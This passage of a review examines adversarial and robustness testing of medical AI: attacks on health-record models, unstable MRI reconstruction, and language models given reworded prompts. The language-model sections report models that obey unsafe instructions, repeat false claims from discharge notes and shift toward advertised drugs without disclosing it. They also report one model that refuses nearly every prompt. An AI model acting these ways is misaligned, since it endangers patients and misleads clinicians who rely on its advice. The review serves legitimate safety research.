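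Another weakness of the map of sensitive hours is that many values were missing. The team filled each gap with the patient's average for that measurement, so an attack may have changed some entries that nobody had measured. A real laboratory error would also affect that average, and so could alter many hours at once.

### Swapping diagnosis codes

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) attacked models that predict disease from the diagnosis codes in insurance claims, using only the models' output. It removed codes to see which ones affected the prediction, learned by trial and error which positions to attack, and tried up to ten substitutes from the same diagnostic category. It could replace at most five codes, about 3% of the roughly 164 in a typical record from the heart-failure data.

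On average across three models, the attack succeeded for 12% of patients in the heart-failure data and 15% in both the kidney-disease and dementia data. These percentages include all test patients, even those the models had already misclassified, so the attack overturned a somewhat higher share of correct predictions. One model, based on the transformer, resisted the attack much better than the others on two of the three datasets.

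In one example, three substitutions lowered a patient's score for heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. The program replaced lower back pain with a neck complaint, one chronic lung disease with another, and alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission. Swapping back pain for neck pain should hardly affect a prediction of heart failure, but the change in the patient's drinking might. Ye and colleagues treat all three substitutions as preserving the record's meaning because each new code is in the same category as the old one, but a category can contain conditions with quite different risks.

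In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) argue that counting changed codes is too crude, because some codes matter much more than others. Their program can add, remove or replace a code. Any new code must be close to an existing one in the coding hierarchy and often occur alongside it in real records. This should exclude unlikely pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the hierarchy but almost never appear together. A neural network also computes embeddings of the patient's history before and after the change, and their similarity must be at least 0.90.

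The team attacked four models that predict how soon a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury. They measured performance with the c-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The engineered edits lowered one model's c-index from 0.71 to 0.08, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed. Randomly chosen edits lowered that model's c-index only to 0.64, but they lowered another model's from 0.65 to 0.33.

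The fall to 0.08 is close to a worst case, because the program altered the records of everyone in the test set and used the true outcomes to decide whose predicted time to raise and whose to lower. A real attacker would rarely know who was going to develop kidney injury.

The program added a heart attack diagnosis more often than any other, in 12.4% of its attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research that found a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. A model that ignored a heart attack diagnosis would be worse, yet the model's response to it counts towards the attack's success. The similarity check probably accepted the added code because one more diagnosis among about 66 barely changes the embedding of the whole history.

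Misspelling words in a clinical note is a cleaner test because a doctor would still read the note correctly, so the diagnosis codes should not change. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) describes misspellings such as "hypertnesion" that changed the codes a network assigned to notes. In one case, chronic kidney disease disappeared from the network's top five codes, and diabetes and a urinary infection appeared. A spelling checker might prevent many of these errors.

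### Rules against impossible patients

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) tests the effect of altered answers on a program that chooses up to eight questions for each person and then predicts whether that person will die within four years. The data came from a large American health survey. To keep the altered answers believable, Liu wrote 247 rules about which values and combinations are possible. For example, a pregnant patient must be a woman aged 15 to 50.

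The rules mostly repaired impossible records instead of rejecting them. If an attack marked a man as pregnant, the program changed his pregnancy status back and kept the other alterations. The appendix gives a rejection rate of 1.7%, while the main text gives 0%. The paper's headline figure of 97.6% for clinically plausible examples is the share of combinations of attack method and size limit that passed a first check (41 of 42), not the share of altered records that were plausible.

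Some of Liu's example rules could not have constrained these attacks because they limit blood glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the model's 50 inputs. Many of those inputs are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a doctor has ever diagnosed cancer. Unless a rule rounds the answer back, a small gradient step changes a "yes" to a number slightly below the one that represents "yes", which nobody could enter in a questionnaire.

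The six attack methods succeeded for 33% to 65% of people, averaged over seven limits on the size of the change. But Liu scaled the inputs to between −1 and 1, so the largest limit, 2.0, lets any answer change to any other. At the smallest limit, 0.1, the attacks succeeded for 18% to 37% of people. Even that limit allows age to change by more than three years. The attacks started from 1,000 correct predictions, and only 4.5% of people in the survey data died, so most successful attacks probably changed a correct prediction of survival to a prediction of death.

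The evidence doesn't support Liu's conclusion that models of tabular data are more vulnerable than image models. In the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, far smaller changes reduced the accuracy of three medical image models to 0%.

### When the model ought to respond

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has spent 48 hours in intensive care. Her record is invented, as are the ranges used to scale it: 0 to 600 for platelets (in billions per litre), 2 to 8 for potassium (in millimoles per litre) and 30 to 180 for heart rate. Here are three ways to alter it:

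| Change | Largest change to one entry | Total change | Entries changed | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets from 250 to 340 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | None, since both are normal |
| Potassium from 5.6 to 6.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | From slightly high to an emergency |
| Heart rate one beat per minute higher in every hour | 0.007 | 0.32 | 48 | None |

The platelet and potassium changes are identical by every numerical measure in the table, and neither exceeds the largest change that was enough to alter the prediction for most of Sun's patients. But a potassium level of 6.5 can stop the heart, so a model would be right to raise the woman's predicted risk of death sharply. An attack study that kept her original outcome as the correct answer would count this as an error. The change in heart rate has no clinical significance, although it is the largest by total size and by number of entries.

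All three altered records describe possible patients, so validity rules would not help here. Such rules are useful for judging whether a hospital's software would notice the tampering, but not whether the altered patient has the same risk as the original. Liu correctly describes a change in age from 45 to 55 as realistic, but ten more years roughly double an adult's risk of dying, so the prediction should change.

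Limits on the size of a change make most sense when all the inputs are of the same kind, such as the voltages in a heart tracing. Limits on the number of entries changed suit typing errors, or an attacker who can reach only part of a record, but the one entry changed may be the one that matters. Sun and colleagues scored each attack on both its largest change and the share of entries it altered. These two measures still would not distinguish the potassium change from the platelet change.

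A health record often does not determine the correct answer. A cardiologist can tell whether an altered tracing still shows atrial fibrillation, but nobody can tell whether the patient in an altered intensive-care record would have died, because no such patient existed. A fairer test would change each laboratory value only within its known measurement error, and would swap codes only when doctors consider them equivalent for the outcome being predicted. Attacks would succeed less often under these limits, but each success would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

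### How little has been tested

There is little research on attacks outside imaging. Balendran and colleagues found that about 90% of the adversarial work in their review tested deep learning models on images. They left out papers that only proposed a new attack, so the review probably understates the amount of work on records. Even so, the record studies described here each used a different dataset, and none attacked a model that a hospital was using. The most recent study, by Liu alone, used survey answers instead of hospital records.

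The review also covered only attacks on deep learning models, whereas many hospital models, including both versions of Epic's sepsis model, are simpler. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models and other machine learning methods are vulnerable to adversarial attacks too. But a model with few inputs may be less exposed to tiny changes. In the linear model of an image described earlier, an attacker's advantage over random noise was 224, the square root of the number of pixels. The same calculation gives about 30 for Sun's 912 entries and 7 for Liu's 50 inputs.

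This may partly explain why Sun's attacks needed changes of up to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, whereas Ma and colleagues needed only 0.004 per pixel to defeat models of retinal photographs and chest X-rays. But Sun's team also restricted its attacks to a few entries, which makes each change larger. Attacking a hospital's regression model and a neural network trained on the same records, under the same limits, would better show how much the number of inputs matters.

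## Small changes that corrupt reconstructed MRI scans

The models described so far receive a finished image or record and return a prediction. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a neural network may also produce the image itself. If the network adds a false tumour or removes a real one, the radiologist usually has no other version of the scan to check against.

### Why different images fit the same scan

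An MRI scanner does not record pixels. Each of its measurements describes how strongly one pattern of stripes is present across the whole slice. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry the overall shapes, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry edges and fine detail. With a full set of measurements, software can compute the image directly. Collecting them takes time, so hospitals shorten the scan by recording only some of the frequencies. A fourfold acceleration records about a quarter. The problem is then to find the image x from the measurements y, where:

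y = Ax + noise

Here x is a list of N pixel values, y is a shorter list of m measurements, and A is the calculation that turns an image into the recorded frequencies. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that with fewer measurements than pixels, the measurements generally cannot determine a unique image, even without noise.

An accelerated MRI scan records only some of an image's frequencies, so different images can fit the same measurements. For example, an image of two pixels has two frequency components, the sum of the pixels and the difference between them. If the scanner records only the sum, and the sum is 10, the pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, but a scan with fourfold acceleration provides only 16,384 measurements. That leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing any measurement.

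A reconstruction method therefore has to choose among the images that fit. Classical methods assume that images are simple in some respect. Total-variation minimisation, for example, picks the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels, which here would be 5 and 5. A network instead learns from past scans which images are likely. Developers take full scans, delete some of the measurements, and train the network to recover the full image. If the left pixel was usually much brighter in those scans, the network might output 9 and 1.

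### Three failures in six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, tested four networks for MRI and two for CT. Taking fewer measurements can also save time or radiation in CT. They used a gradient search, like those used against diagnostic images, to find the tiny changes that most damaged the reconstruction. They added playing-card symbols and letters to the images to see whether details the size of a small tumour survived. They also gave the networks more measurements than they had been trained with. A dash means that the main article gives no result.

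| Network | Training images | Tiny engineered change | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe distortion | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe artefacts | Somewhat degraded | No improvement |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | Patients' CT scans | Severe artefacts, but less unstable | – | Worse image |
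| Ell 50 | Drawings of ellipses | – | All lost | Much worse image |

The smallest change to Deep MRI's input was invisible but left an artefact that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. That is more worrying than the effect of the largest change, which produced an image any doctor would reject. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in the brain image faded as the change grew, and what remained looked like ordinary scanner noise. The same changes hardly affected a classical method. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstructions.

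The result for Ell 50 is expected, since it was trained only on ellipses. The failures with extra measurements matter more in practice, because staff can change the sampling rate for every patient on some scanners. A network probably learns to remove the particular artefacts that one sampling pattern causes, so a hospital might need a separate network for each setting.

### Attacking the classical methods too

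Antun and colleagues tested the classical method on changes designed to harm a neural network. A fair comparison needs a separate search for the changes that most harm each method. Nobody expects an attacker to tamper with MRI scans this way, so such a search is meant to show how bad an error could get.

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared total-variation minimisation with more than 25 networks they had trained. For each method, they searched for the perturbation of a given size that caused the largest reconstruction error, then plotted the error against the size. The search is harder for total variation because the method solves a new optimisation problem for every image. They wrote out the solver's steps as one long calculation so that a program could compute the gradient through all of them.

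They tested the methods on artificial signals, drawings of ellipses, and real knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection from New York University. In every setting, some networks were at least as robust as total variation. On knee scans reconstructed from 17% of the measurements, the networks were more robust than total variation on average over 30 images.

The errors looked different, though. Total variation blurred fine detail until the knee resembled an oil painting. The networks' images stayed sharp, but under large perturbations tiny vessel-like structures appeared in the fat around the joint. A radiologist can see that a blurred image is missing detail, but has no similar cue that a sharp vessel is false. Two methods with the same numerical error may therefore not be equally safe.

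*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared four reconstruction methods on ten knee images at fourfold acceleration. Two were trained networks, a simple U-net and the more advanced VarNet. The others were a classical method and an untrained network fitted separately to each scan. The researchers designed perturbations for each method and then applied them to all four.

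Perturbations designed for the U-net only mildly affected the classical method, much as Antun and colleagues had found. But perturbations designed for the classical method harmed it significantly and only mildly affected the U-net. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods because a gradient search may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another. The same caution applies to Genzel's comparison.

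These replies are convincing evidence that methods other than neural networks can also be sensitive to worst-case errors. They do not show that the six networks Antun and colleagues tested are stable, and Genzel and colleagues state that they do not claim every network is stable.

Genzel and colleagues suggest a cause. When a developer makes training data by deleting measurements from a full scan, the remaining measurements match the target image exactly, because the image was computed from them. A network can then learn a rule that is accurate but fragile. When one network was trained without added noise, its error on images of handwritten digits rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. Adding fresh random noise to the measurements during training made the error grow gradually instead. Missing noise cannot be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP's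 training data included noise.

Stable reconstruction also does not protect a diagnostic model that analyses the resulting images. Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed images of digits to a classifier and found perturbations that made it misclassify digits a person could still recognise. This happened with both classical and learned reconstruction.

### The limit that training cannot remove

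Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove that some instability is the price of recovering detail. Take an image x of a healthy brain and an image x + z of the same brain with a tumour z. Write ‖z‖ for the size of the tumour, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Suppose that a method reconstructs both images with an error of at most η. The two reconstructions must then differ by at least ‖z‖ − 2η. But the measurements differ only by Az, so:

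amplification ≥ (‖z‖ − 2η) / ‖Az‖

In their example, the tumour has a size of 0.4 but changes the measurements by only 0.0056, because it is small and the scanner records mainly low frequencies. A method that reconstructed both images perfectly would have to amplify this difference about 70-fold. A measurement error of 0.0056 in the wrong direction would then add the tumour to the image of the healthy brain or remove it from the other image. The team trained a network to recover both images and found perturbations that did this. The classical method was stable but did not show the tumour.

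The proof applies to any reconstruction method, so the choice remains even with a larger network or a better training procedure. Requiring the reconstruction to agree with the measurements does not help either, because the images with and without the tumour agree with them almost equally well.

By the same square-root rule as for diagnostic images, random noise across 16,384 measurements would have to be about 128 times as large as an engineered error to have the same effect. To match an engineered error of 0.0056, the noise would need a total size of about 0.7. This fits Genzel's finding that the networks coped well with random noise.

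Some networks are worse than this calculation suggests. Gottschling and colleagues found that even a single random draw of noise, added to an image, made Deep MRI produce a false dark area. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that imperceptible engineered changes also cause false details in networks modelled on classical algorithms. It concludes that noise alone could easily do the same, but results from engineered changes are weak evidence for that.

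### Telling the two kinds of fault apart

Whether better training could save a lesion depends on how Az, the change the lesion makes to the measurements, compares with the noise. If Az is clearly larger than the noise and the network still loses the lesion, the network is at fault. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP preserved symbols that were not in their training data, so a network does not need to be trained on every kind of detail. Deep MRI also made better images from more measurements, so the failure to do so is avoidable too.

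If a lesion changes the measurements by less than the noise, a network cannot reliably reconstruct it, and the remedy is to record more frequencies or different ones. The choice of frequencies can matter as much as their number. Genzel and colleagues repeated their attack with the parallel lines of measurements used in the fastMRI competition. Both total variation and a network now produced line-shaped artefacts, even though this pattern recorded 23% of the frequencies and the earlier radial pattern recorded only 17%.

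A hospital can check for some of these faults by applying A to the reconstructed image and comparing the result with the recorded measurements. According to *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), this can reveal details that a network has wrongly added or removed, but only if they leave a distinguishable trace in the measurements. The same study inserted details into scans, including abnormalities that clinicians had marked in fastMRI images. In its examples, a U-net produced nearly the same image with and without the inserted detail.

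### Changed scanners, anatomy and sampling

Distribution shifts also affect reconstruction. Darestani and colleagues switched their four methods from fastMRI knee scans to 18 knee scans from a Stanford collection, from knees to brains, and from brains to knees. All four methods got worse by similar amounts. This included the classical method, because developers tune its settings on particular data. The best method before the shift was usually still the best afterwards. But the team had to adjust the resolution of the Stanford data by hand before VarNet worked on it, and a hospital might not know to do that.

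More recent results are less reassuring about some networks. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested several methods on brain scans whose anatomy and contrast both differed from the training data. It measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

A shift harms some methods more than others. One network, Deep-JSense, had a negative average PSNR in most cases, meaning its typical error was larger than the brightest possible pixel value. The study's proposed method, which learns what images look like separately from how the scanner samples them, beat total variation by about 2 decibels, or roughly 37% less squared error.

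The simplest remedy is to train on more varied data. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (Lin and Heckel, 2023) found that networks trained on several scanners and anatomies did at least as well on new data as networks trained on the best single source, without doing worse on familiar data. *Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training on varied resolutions.

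Another remedy is to adapt the reconstruction method to each new scan. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) tested this at eightfold acceleration. Adaptation scored 1.2 decibels higher than a rival method on a new anatomy, 2.1 higher at a new centre, and 1.6 higher when anatomy, centre and type of scan all changed.

Software can also warn staff that a scan is unfamiliar. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to measure the shift from brain scans to knee or prostate scans using only the incomplete measurements. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026), changing the sampling pattern increased both the reconstruction error and the uncertainty that the software predicted, so staff would have noticed the loss of quality.

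### Whether small lesions survive

Gains in decibels are a poor measure of how well a network preserves small lesions. A lesion of 10 pixels fills about 0.01% of a 320 × 320 image, so a network could erase it and barely change the average error. Darestani and colleagues therefore measured the error only where the lesions were, in 22 knee images with marked abnormalities. VarNet did best and the classical method worst, the same order as for overall quality. This is the best argument that networks with better overall quality also preserve more lesions, but the sample is small and no radiologist read the images. Darestani and colleagues also cite an image from the fastMRI competition in which every network missed a torn meniscus, an injury that may need surgery.

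False details can appear even at modest acceleration. For *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), researchers and a medical officer examined patches that an automatic method had flagged in images that a U-net reconstructed from threefold accelerated scans. Nearly all the patches contained an anomaly, though they came from only four images. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that too much smoothing can imitate a dark smudge typical of cancer, and that subtle signs near the edge of the prostate can disappear. It advises similar caution with conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

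Few researchers have asked radiologists to check reconstructed scans. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed 263 studies, of which 63 stated the acceleration. Of the 14 that used at least eightfold acceleration, where lesions are most at risk, nine reported no assessment by a human reader. Such an assessment would need no extra scanning, because developers already make their training data by deleting measurements from full scans. Radiologists could read the accelerated version of each scan first and the full version some weeks later, then count the lesions that appear in only one of them.

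## Language models given reworded medical cases

A large language model receives whatever a doctor or patient types. Two people with the same illness may describe it differently, and one may misspell many words. If the medical facts are the same, the model should give both the same advice.

### Why wording affects the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far:

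P(next token | all earlier tokens)

Software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Every token in the message affects the probabilities, so a spelling mistake or a greeting can change the answer. Because the draw is random, even an identical message can get different answers on different days.

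A model can also use writing style as a shortcut for judging whether a statement is true, much as the X-ray models used hospital markings. Formal medical prose is usually more accurate than internet forum posts, so a model may learn to trust formal prose and accept a mistake in a formal note.

### Rewording a case and changing its facts

A rewording test changes the text but not the correct answer. A changed-fact test alters something medically important, so the answer should change too.

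| Change to the case | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | No |
| "Tylenol" becomes "acetaminophen", the same drug | No |
| The answer options appear in a different order | No |
| A patient who needs penicillin turns out to be allergic to it | Yes |
| A patient with a fever has just returned from a region with malaria | Yes |

A model has to pass both kinds of test, but it isn't always obvious which test a change belongs in. Someone who writes "the worst headache of my life" may just write dramatically, but doctors treat a sudden, very severe headache as a possible sign of bleeding in the brain. Researchers who make a message more dramatic therefore need a doctor to check that they haven't changed the medical facts.

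Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) made non-clinical changes to patients' messages, such as adding typing errors or making the tone more uncertain or dramatic. The changes made models more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Wrongly advising a patient to stay at home is more dangerous than wrongly advising a visit, because the patient doesn't see a doctor who might correct the error.

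Models can also know a fact in one wording and fail to use it in another. For *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, researchers at Mass General Brigham confirmed that three GPT models and two Llama models could match brand-name drugs with their generic names. They then sent each model 50 illogical requests, such as to write a note saying that Tylenol had new side effects and that people should take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. The study's preprint, *When Helpfulness Backfires*, concludes that models do not reliably refuse such requests, even when they have the knowledge to spot the error.

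A newer experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, added an advertisement to the prompt without changing the case or the treatment options. As Singh reports in *Your AI Health Advice May Be Influenced by Drug Ads, Study Finds*, the researchers gave 33 cases written by doctors to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some prompts began with a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

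The changed answers may still have been reasonable, since several drugs can suit the same patient. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. But a patient would probably want to know that an advertisement had influenced the choice, and the models acknowledged this in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers.

### Removing the familiar answer

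Multiple-choice exams are a common test of medical knowledge, but a model can sometimes answer correctly by recognising a phrase that often accompanies the symptoms. Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell, which is consistent with the models having relied partly on recognising familiar answers.

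Another possible explanation is that the altered question is harder. In the original, a model that recognises the right treatment can ignore the other three options, but in the altered version it has to reject all three. If it judges each wrong option correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). A model could therefore lose many points without having relied on familiar phrases. Giving doctors both versions would show how much of the fall comes from the extra difficulty.

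### Average accuracy and consistency

A model's average accuracy over many wordings can hide how often its answer depends on the wording. Suppose two models each answer 100 cases, and each case comes in five wordings with the same correct answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases right in all five wordings | 90 | 50 |
| Cases right in four of the five | 0 | 50 |
| Cases wrong in all five | 10 | 0 |
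| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of cases right in every wording | 90% | 50% |

Write cᵢⱼ = 1 if the model answers case i correctly in wording j, and 0 if it does not. With n cases and k wordings:

average accuracy = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

share right in every wording = (1/n) Σᵢ (smallest cᵢⱼ over the k wordings)

If a model's average accuracy across k wordings of each case is a, the share of cases it answers correctly in every wording can range from 1 − k(1 − a) to a. With 90% average accuracy and five wordings, the range is 50% to 90%, and the two models in the table are at the two ends of that range. With ten wordings, the lower limit is 0%. A developer can therefore make a model look more consistent by testing fewer wordings, so any report of the result has to include the number of wordings.

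Model B is not clearly worse than Model A. A patient who asks either model once, in a random wording, has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. Software could also put each case to Model B in all five wordings and take the most common answer, which would be right in all 100 cases. Doing the same with Model A would not make it more accurate.

But Model B is much harder to check. A hospital that tests each case in one random wording will find all ten cases that Model A gets wrong, but only about ten of the 50 in which Model B can fail. Staff may wrongly conclude that the other 40 are safe.

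### Unsafe instructions and repeated runs

Models draw their words at random, so two wordings of a question can get different answers by chance. If researchers ask each question only once in each wording, they cannot distinguish this chance variation from an effect of the wording. They first need to repeat the same question unchanged to measure how much the answers vary.

A Mount Sinai study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026 included such repeats. According to Market Business News, it tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters others can use. Of the 601 cases, 501 were variants of 50 invented templates and 100 came from a database of real hospital records. Each case included an instruction that conflicted with the patient's safety. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices* gives the example of skipping recommended blood tests to reduce the staff's workload.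 Some versions presented the instruction as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The model then chose one of four actions, which included obeying, keeping to the recommended tests and asking a clinician for help.

The share of potentially harmful answers fell from 16.6% to 10.1% with a short reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests, and it fell for 19 of the 20 models. The reminder is itself a change of wording, so a hospital should test a model with the same standing instructions that the model will have in practice.

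The researchers ran each combination ten times. In 80.4% of these groups, all ten answers fell into the same category. Some of the other groups contained both safe and potentially harmful answers. The researchers also randomised the order of the answer options, so some of this disagreement may have come from the order rather than the model's random sampling. A high rate of agreement does not show that the answers are safe, because all ten answers in a group could be harmful.

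Rare failures take many runs to find. If a model obeys a particular unsafe instruction one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. This helps justify the study's more than ten million answers, but they come from only 601 cases and provide little evidence about kinds of instruction that the cases left out. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not use it to estimate the risk in hospitals.

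### False advice in discharge notes

A model can pass on bad advice that is already in a patient's record, even if nobody gives it an unsafe instruction. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in a 2025 study of six models, the models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values and clinical signs in up to 83% of simulated cases. Simple warnings in the prompt reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

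Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale in *The Lancet Digital Health*, testing 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three sets of material: real hospital discharge notes, each with a single false recommendation inserted by doctors; 140 examples of misinformation from social media; and invented cases that doctors had checked. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information.

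Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note and 8.9% when it came from Reddit. Across all three sets, they accepted it in about 32% of cases, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, told journalists that a claim's wording affects these models more than whether it is correct.

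The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit posts only weakly supports that conclusion, because the claims differed in content as well as style. One false recommendation in the notes was to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, while the social media posts included a claim about putting garlic in the rectum. Many people without medical training would also be more suspicious of the garlic claim. To separate style from content, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

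The study's other experiment comes closer to this. It kept the claim the same and changed how the prompt introduced it, using ten kinds of faulty argument. Models accepted the claim more often when the prompt stated that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and also when the prompt warned that ignoring it could have serious consequences. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt stated that many people supported the claim.

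The models also had to report whether the prompt contained a fallacy, which may explain that fall. An appeal to popularity is a textbook fallacy, so it may have served as a hint that something was wrong. Real notes do not include that question. The effect of the senior clinician probably matters more for hospitals, where endorsements from senior doctors are common.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6%, and Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model from 2025, accepted over 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Studies therefore need to report refusals alongside the error rate, just as retinal screening studies need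 to report rejected photographs. They also need to report false alarms, because a model that called every recommendation false would also have accepted none.

### Six fingers and one kidney

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so they can also fail by answering from the text alone. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of them on rare but real anatomy. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as two kidneys fused into one or a hand with six fingers, and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. Models answer the same simple question about both kinds of image, such as how many fingers a hand has. Nobody altered the unusual images, so they are not adversarial examples in the standard sense.

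The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%, so the unusual images were only slightly harder for them. When the kidneys were fused, 96% of the models' answers gave the number of kidneys as two.

Each question comes with two different images, so the benchmark also tests what happens when someone swaps the image. A model that ignored images would give the typical answer equally often for both images. The last column below shows how much less often each model gave the typical answer when the anatomy was unusual.

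| | Correct, typical anatomy | Correct, unusual anatomy | Typical answer to an unusual image | Effect of swapping the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% | 79.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 30.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 31.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 18.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% | 18.9 points |
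| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% | 25.9 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 2.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of all 25 models on typical anatomy, but much of that score came from giving the typical answer regardless of the image. Gemma 3 4B gave the typical answer about equally often whether the image showed typical or unusual anatomy. MedGemma, a medical model with the same architecture, gave answers that depended much more on the image. It scored 26 points higher than Gemma on typical anatomy but no better on unusual anatomy.

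Removing the image would be a cruder version of this test. A model that always gave the typical answer without an image would score 100% on the questions about typical anatomy and 0% on the rest. A high score on images of typical anatomy is therefore poor evidence that a model used them.

The problem barely affects scores on ordinary test sets because each variant is so rare. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common kind of fused kidney. A model that missed every horseshoe kidney in a test set of 10,000 ordinary scans would lose about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

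Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models that rare anatomy was possible raised accuracy on the unusual images by 4 to 14 points for all but one of the models in that test. Model size made almost no difference. Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. Letting models reason for longer changed accuracy by at most 4 points. When they could answer "unsure", the leading models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images, so a hospital could not rely on them to pass difficult cases to a radiologist.

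### Leading questions about scans

The wording of a question can also change how accurately a model reads a scan. In *Med-R²*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2019 study of attacks on medical images) asked 14 vision-language models questions about CT and MRI scans, using helpful, neutral and misleading wording. Hulu-Med-14B, the best of them at questions about lesions, detected abnormalities with an accuracy of 96.1% with helpful wording, 92.9% with neutral wording and 65.7% with misleading wording. Its accuracy in identifying the type of lesion was 87.8%, 60.2% and 27.9% respectively.

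The team concludes that models depend heavily on correct prompts to guess the answer. The misleading questions are good evidence for this, because the scan and the correct answer had not changed. The helpful questions are weaker evidence, because some of them included a box around the relevant part of the image, which is information a radiologist would also use.

Training Hulu-Med on questions like the benchmark's improved its accuracy, especially on misleading questions. It may have learned to check the scan more carefully, or only to recognise the style of the benchmark's misleading questions. Testing it on misleading questions written by another team would help show which.

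The newest model named in these studies is GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025. It had the highest overall score on Med-R², 67.4%, but scored only 49.9% on questions about lesions. Models from the second half of 2026 may well do better.

### When the answer should depend on the place

A February 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* discusses contextual errors, in which a model gives advice that may be good elsewhere but isn't adjusted to the medical specialty or the place. A cancer specialist and an emergency doctor may need different answers about the same breathless patient, because the cancer specialist is planning months of treatment while the emergency doctor has to rule out a blood clot within the hour.

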